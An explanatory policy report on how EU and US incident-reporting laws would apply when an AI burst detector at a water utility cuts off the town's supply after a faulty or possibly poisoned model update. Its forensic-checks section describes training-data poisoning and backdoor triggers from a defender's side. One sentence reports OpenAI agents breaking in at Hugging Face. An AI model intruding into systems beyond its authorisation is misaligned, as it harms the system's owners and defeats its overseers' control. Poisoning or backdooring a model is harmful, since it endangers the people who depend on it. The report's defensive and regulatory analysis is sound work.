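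| Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Manufacturer to the CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | For vulnerabilities, yes; for incidents, usually |
| NERC CIP-008 (US) | An attack on important grid control systems, or an attempt | Grid company to E-ISAC and CISA | 1 hour; for attempts, the end of the next day | A "malicious act or suspicious event" |
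| CIRCIA (US, pending) | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | Operator to CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Apparently yes |

A CSIRT (computer security incident response team) helps organisations deal with attacks. ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency, and E-ISAC is the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties are the newest in force. According to Taylor Wessing, a law firm, they started on 11 September 2026, and the final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. The duties cover products sold before that date, so the water utility's detector vendor already has to comply. In the UK, the NIS Regulations give operators 72 hours to report, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would also require a first notice within 24 hours.

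The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) does not yet bind any operator, because its reporting deadlines depend on a rule that CISA has to issue. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025, and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still pending on 10 November and does not appear to have been published by early December. The final text is not yet public, and the law firm Wiley says in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that it is unclear how much CISA changed after the public comments.

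Developers of the largest general-purpose models have separate duties. In the EU, they must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, but Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that future incidents of this kind may not be reportable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found such mandates only in China and the EU as of July 2025. California has since given large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, and from January 2027 New York will give them 72 hours.

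### Does a malfunction count as an incident?

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of services that depend on network and information systems. The definition does not require an intruder. If a vendor's update makes the burst detector stop the pumps for no reason, the update has compromised the availability of the pumps' control system.

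A lawyer for the utility could reply that nothing was compromised because the detector ran, the controller obeyed a valid command, and no data changed, but this argument seems weak after a long outage. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) also assumes that operators report AI malfunctions under NIS2, since it discusses NIS2 reports about disruption caused by a malfunctioning AI system.

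The AI Act's definition of a serious incident explicitly includes malfunctions, if they cause certain kinds of harm, even indirectly. The Commission's draft lists misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and temporary downtime as examples. The harm still has to be serious, so an error that staff correct at once is not reportable. DORA covers any unplanned event that compromises a financial firm's systems and harms its data or services, including one caused by a faulty fraud model.

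CIRCIA's definition is narrower, because a cyber incident must actually jeopardise an information system, or the information on it, "without lawful authority". The detector's vendor had the utility's permission to install updates. The utility could argue that it never permitted a broken one, but then almost every software bug would be a cyber incident. CISA's 2024 proposal also excluded events that somebody causes in good faith at the system owner's request, which seems to cover a vendor doing what its contract requires.

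The American approach makes sense for catching attackers, since reports about bugs would bury the ones about break-ins. But a bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. If the detector's vendor sends the same faulty update to 120 utilities and one of them loses its water, the other 119 need to know within hours.

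### Why the AI Act leaves most infrastructure failures to other laws

Once the high-risk rules start in December 2027, a provider will have to report a serious incident as soon as it finds a likely causal link to its AI system. The deadlines in the table are the latest it can report. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the time limit can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so the detector's vendor could have several fewer days to report if the utility is slow to call.

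In its draft guidance, the Commission tries to prevent this by interpreting "immediately" in the deployer's duty to inform the provider as "within 24 hours", a reading Taylor Wessing (2025) calls pragmatic. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer. A utility whose vendor has gone bankrupt might then have to investigate a model it cannot retrain.

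The two-day deadline applies only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible. The Commission's draft lists water contamination as a sign of irreversibility, along with destroyed equipment and substations that take years to replace. A six-hour water outage seems reversible on its own, but it might qualify if it contaminated the mains. A court might not call even that irreversible, because the utility could flush the mains within days. Under the draft, providers who are still unsure after two days should send an initial report.

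Most of this would not apply to infrastructure under the Commission's reading of Article 73(9). If a provider of an Annex III system is subject to EU laws with equivalent reporting duties, that paragraph requires it to report only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. In its draft, the Commission observes that NIS2 and the CER Directive cover all the infrastructure sectors in Annex III, and concludes that the exception applies to AI systems in all of them.

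The draft gives two examples of failures that remain reportable: a system that cuts power to low-income areas first during a shortage, and a model that ranks pipe repairs in a way that delays safe water for some ethnic groups. A vendor would therefore have to tell the AI authority about a discriminatory repair schedule, but not about a detector that cut off a whole town.

Article 73(9) could be read differently, because it refers to the provider's duties and not the deployer's. The water utility has to report under NIS2, but a vendor with 30 employees is probably outside that directive. The vendor has duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, but these mainly cover attacks and security weaknesses. If nobody attacked the detector, the vendor may have no equivalent duty, and a court could decide that Article 73 applies to the vendor in full.

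The Commission's reading avoids a second report about the same outage. But the NIS2 report goes to a cybersecurity body, while the market surveillance authority is the one that can order a vendor to fix or withdraw a dangerous product. Article 73 does not ensure that this authority hears about the detector. The exception may also weaken the rules on evidence, because a report under that article triggers the provider's duty to investigate without destroying evidence.

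The AI Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by August 2025, and the draft appeared that September. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* said the final version was expected to apply from August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published it yet.

### The failed update in the EU

Suppose the utility lets its detector stop the pumps directly, without the flow meter check in the earlier fallback design. At 2 a.m. on Monday 10 January 2028, the vendor installs its yearly model update. At 6 a.m. people start to shower, the pressure falls, and the new model wrongly classifies the drop as a burst and stops the pumps. Staff restart the pumps, but the detector stops them again, so staff send a crew to look for a broken main. At 7 a.m. the shift manager confirms that the town has no water. At noon someone switches the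 detector off, and the supply returns.

Assume that the detector is a high-risk system and too new for the exemption for older models. The reports would then be as follows:

| Deadline | Report | No attacker | Suspected poisoned update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 11 January, 7 a.m. | Utility to CSIRT: NIS2 early warning | Required | Required, and must mention the suspicion |
| Tuesday 11 January, 7 a.m. | Utility to vendor: AI Act notice | Required if the outage is a serious incident | The same |
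| 24 and 72 hours after the vendor learns of it | Vendor to CSIRT and ENISA: Cyber Resilience Act reports | Probably not required | Required if the product's security was affected |
| Thursday 13 January, 7 a.m. | Utility to CSIRT: NIS2 notification | Severity and impact | Also technical traces of the intruder, if available |
| Tuesday 25 January | Vendor to market surveillance authority: AI Act report | Not required under the Commission's draft | The same |
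| Sunday 13 February | Utility to CSIRT: NIS2 final report | Likely root cause and remedies | The same |

The final NIS2 report is due a month after the utility submits the 72-hour notification, so submitting the notification early makes the final report due earlier. If the utility is a critical entity, it may not need a separate CER report, because the CER Directive excludes matters that NIS2 covers and the NIS2 authorities pass on critical entities' reports to the CER authorities.

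The two cases differ little for the utility but much more for the vendor. The utility sends the same three reports to the same office, and in the second case it says that it suspects an attack. If the detector missed bursts because it was badly trained, that is not obviously a failure of the product's security. If an intruder got into the vendor's training system, the vendor has to report within a day and also inform affected customers.

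After a utility sends its early warning, the CSIRT should respond within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if the utility asks, advice on limiting the damage. For a utility without security staff, this may be the quickest way to learn whether neighbouring towns have the same problem. Under NIS2, notifying does not by itself increase the utility's liability, but this does not protect the utility from what the report reveals, for example that it let an untested update control the pumps.

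### The same failure in the US

An American utility would have different duties. The most urgent comes from federal drinking water rules rather than AI or cybersecurity rules. The utility must warn customers and consult its state regulator within 24 hours if the loss of pressure creates a serious short-term danger to health.

| Deadline | Report | No attacker | Suspected poisoned update |
|---|---|---|---|
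| 24 hours after learning of the danger | Utility to customers and the state drinking water regulator | Required if the water may be unsafe | The same |
| 72 hours after reasonably believing that a cyber incident occurred | Utility to CISA, under CIRCIA | Apparently not required | Voluntary now, probably required later |
| 24 hours after paying | Utility to CISA, under CIRCIA | Does not arise | Only for a ransom payment, once the rule applies |
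| None | Utility to the FBI, CISA or WaterISAC | Voluntary | Voluntary |

CISA's 2024 proposal covered water systems serving more than 3,300 people, so a typical town would have to report if the final rule keeps that threshold. Mascellino notes that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. Some states have their own reporting rules for public bodies.

If no attacker was involved, the state regulator would learn that the town lost pressure, but it might never learn that an AI update caused it. The vendor has no general federal duty to warn the government or its other customers. Unless a contract requires a warning, those customers may learn of the failure only from news reports.

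A grid company has stricter duties. Under CIP-008, it must notify E-ISAC and CISA within an hour of determining that an attack disrupted a covered control system. It may also have to send the Department of Energy Form OE-417, which covers large power cuts whatever their cause. If a faulty model blacked out a city, the company would therefore have to report the blackout under OE-417, but not under CIP-008 unless it found the event suspicious.

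*CIRCIA Harmonization*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, says that grid companies made only 16 reports under CIP-008 in the standard's first four years, none of them in the more serious category for attacks that succeeded. Successful attacks on these systems may be that rare, or companies may be explaining ambiguous events as malfunctions, which is easier when the definition requires malice or suspicion.

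### Could the utility tell the two cases apart in time?

At 7 a.m. on Monday, a bad update and a poisoned one look the same. In both cases the file came through the vendor's maintenance account, and it may have a valid signature. The utility and its vendor can run several checks, but the ones that reveal an attacker's work before the release are the slowest:

| Check | What it requires | What it can establish | Likely time |
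|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the installed file's hash with the vendor's release | A hash from a source the intruder cannot change | Whether someone replaced the file after the release | Minutes |
| Replay Monday's readings through the old and new models | Both models and the recorded readings | Whether the update caused the false bursts | A few hours |
| Review logins to the maintenance account | Logs stored away from the detector's computer | Whether a stranger used the account | Hours to days |
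| Compare the training records with an earlier copy | A copy made before each retraining | Whether someone relabelled bursts or normal readings | Days |
| Search the weights for a backdoor | The weights and a specialist | Possibly a trigger | Weeks, perhaps without a result |

The replay is probably the most useful check on the first day. If the old model classifies Monday's readings as normal and the new one classifies them as a burst, the update is the problem and the utility can safely go back to the old version. But the replay does not show whether anyone caused the problem on purpose, because a vendor that mislabelled some records by accident could produce the same weights as an attacker who mislabelled them deliberately.

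The utility will therefore have to report while it is still unsure. Suppose one bad update in 50 is malicious, and staff find a login to the maintenance account from an unfamiliar address. If such a login accompanies 60% of malicious updates and 2% of honest ones, the probability of an attack is

(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.02) ≈ 0.38

These numbers are invented, but real evidence will often be about this ambiguous. NIS2 handles such ambiguity fairly well because the operator only has to state in the early warning whether it suspects a malicious cause, and it can revise this two days later. Under CIRCIA, the 72 hours start only once the operator reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred, and it is debatable whether 38% is enough for a reasonable belief.

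CIRCIA's test gives an operator more time to investigate and should produce fewer false alarms. It also gives operators a reason not to investigate, since one that never checks the login records may never form the belief. CISA tried to limit this in its proposal by saying that the preliminary analysis should normally take hours, not days.

### Keeping the evidence

None of these checks works if the utility has kept only the current model. It needs every version of the detector it has used, with the settings and software to run it, the installation dates and the hashes. It also needs the detector's inputs and outputs, the login records, and a copy of the data it sent for each retraining. Storage is not much of an excuse for failing to keep these records, because twenty sensors that report once a minute produce about 10.5 million readings a year, or roughly 84 megabytes at eight bytes each.

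Repairs pose a harder problem because they destroy evidence. The vendor's natural reaction on Monday morning is to connect to the detector and overwrite the faulty model with a corrected one. Article 73(6) of the AI Act forbids a provider to alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it informs the authorities first. The European Commission counts software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified logs as possible alterations.

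This should not delay the return of the water supply. Staff can disconnect the detector, run the pumps without it, and copy its disk before anyone installs a new version. A spare computer would be better, because the utility could put the original in a locked cupboard. Restarting the original can erase its memory, including any traces of an intruder, so staff should know in advance whom to ask before doing so.

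CISA's 2024 proposal would require operators to keep logs and other forensic evidence for two years after their last report about an incident. This would protect only the evidence an operator still has when it realises it may need to report. If a system deletes its logs after 30 days, the operator will have no record of the start of a poisoning attack that began months earlier.

When the control room's language model fails, the cloud company holds nearly all the evidence. If a shift worker follows dangerous advice, the utility can save the question, the answer and the documents the model read, but not the model itself. It should ask the cloud company the same day to preserve the model version, the standing instructions and the filter settings. Ideally, the contract already requires this. Even then, the model's built-in randomness may make the answer impossible to reproduce, so the utility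 needs the saved original as a record of what the worker was told.

### Near misses and voluntary reports

Suppose instead that the vendor finds the fault while testing the update and never installs it. NIS2 defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised a system but did not, and operators may report it voluntarily. If the detector had stopped the pumps for five minutes before staff intervened, that would be an actual incident. The utility might have to report it even if few customers noticed, because it may have been "capable of causing" severe disruption.

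The other laws also differ on near misses. CIP-008 covers attempted attacks, while CIRCIA excludes incidents that threaten a system without actually jeopardising it. The AI Act doesn't require near-miss reports. These could be the most informative reports about AI, because serious failures are rare and a detector may produce dozens of odd results before one of them cuts off service to a town.

Operators hesitate to volunteer such information because it could help an attacker, a plaintiff or an inspector. Under NIS2, a voluntary report cannot impose additional duties on the operator, although this protection does not block criminal investigations. Member states must also enable operators to share information on threats, weaknesses and near misses with one another and, where relevant, with suppliers. The detector's customers could warn one another about a bad update this way.

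In the US, operators can ask CISA to treat a voluntary report as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, which keeps it from public disclosure. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over sharing threat information. The act defines a threat in terms of an unauthorised effort to harm a system. A utility that shares an intruder's address is therefore protected, but one that tells its neighbours about a vendor's badly trained model may not be. The vendor could complain that the warning damaged its business.

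Congress has renewed the 2015 act only for short periods since its original expiry date in September 2025. Geller (2026) reports in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* that the government already worries it knows too little about growing threats, and that the expiry of a key law could make this worse. In a memo on 7 December, the White House told regulators to review their policies and "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing". This may help with regulators that have used reports against the companies that submitted them, but it cannot replace the legal protection that only Congress can grant.

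### Do the forms ask about AI?

CISA introduced a more detailed incident form in November 2026. According to Mascellino, organizations use it to report whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, and to describe what happened in MITRE ATT&CK terms. Mascellino mentions no question about AI, and MITRE catalogues attacks on AI separately, in ATLAS. A utility could describe a suspected poisoned model in its own words, but CISA would have trouble finding all such reports later.

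NIS2's final report must describe the likely type of threat or root cause. An operator could truthfully write "faulty software update" without revealing that the software was a machine-learning model. The national authorities then send ENISA anonymised summaries every three months, which could easily omit any detail about the model. The AI Act's reporting template is specific to AI, but under the Commission's draft, few infrastructure failures would be reported using it.

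As a result, governments may be unable to say how often AI interrupts essential services. An easy fix would be to add fields to each form for whether an AI system contributed to the incident and, if so, its name, version and the hash of its weights. Many operators would have to answer "unknown", but a few matching hashes in reports from different towns could reveal a shared fault within a day. Until the forms change, operators can put these details in the free-text description.

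### Are there too many reports?

Operators complain that one incident can require several reports under different definitions and deadlines. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies. Ampyx Cyber describes a GAO panel where financial-sector participants listed reporting deadlines of 72 hours for the credit union regulator, 24 to 72 hours under the proposed CIRCIA rule, and four business days for the Securities and Exchange Commission.

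The number 117 overstates the problem for any one operator. Of the 19 regulations that GAO assigned to energy, only CIP-008 and OE-417 require incident reports, though energy companies also face rules written for pipelines, nuclear plants or all sectors. GAO's panel had only six industry representatives, none from a municipal utility. Still, reporting can interfere with recovery, because at a small utility the person who fills in the forms may also be the one who knows how to restart the pumps. The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110* says that reporting should not divert resources from handling the incident, but operators must still meet the 24-hour deadline.

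More than one authority also has good reason to receive a report. A CSIRT needs technical traces it can use to warn others, a drinking water regulator needs to know whether the tap water is safe to drink, and a product authority has to decide whether the detector is safe to sell. They can all receive the report without the utility writing to each of them separately.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single portal, run by ENISA, where operators would submit incident reports. ENISA would pass them to the authorities responsible under NIS2, the CER Directive, DORA and the EU's data protection and digital identity laws. The proposal does not appear to include reports under Article 73 of the AI Act. A portal would reduce duplicate filing, but it would not by itself align the laws' definitions or deadlines. It would also hold descriptions of weaknesses at thousands of critical operators,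 which would make it an attractive target for attackers.

The US is trying to reduce overlapping reporting requirements through the CIRCIA rule. The law lets an operator skip the report to CISA if it must give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time and that agency has an agreement with CISA. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements. Operators cannot check this until the rule's text is public.

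Grid companies may submit their CIP-008 reports on the OE-417 form, so one document can satisfy both rules even though their triggers differ. Other sectors could also adopt a shared form without waiting for legislators to agree on a common definition. For the water utility, one form listing the time, the effect on customers, the suspected cause and the model version would give each authority most of what it needs on the first day.
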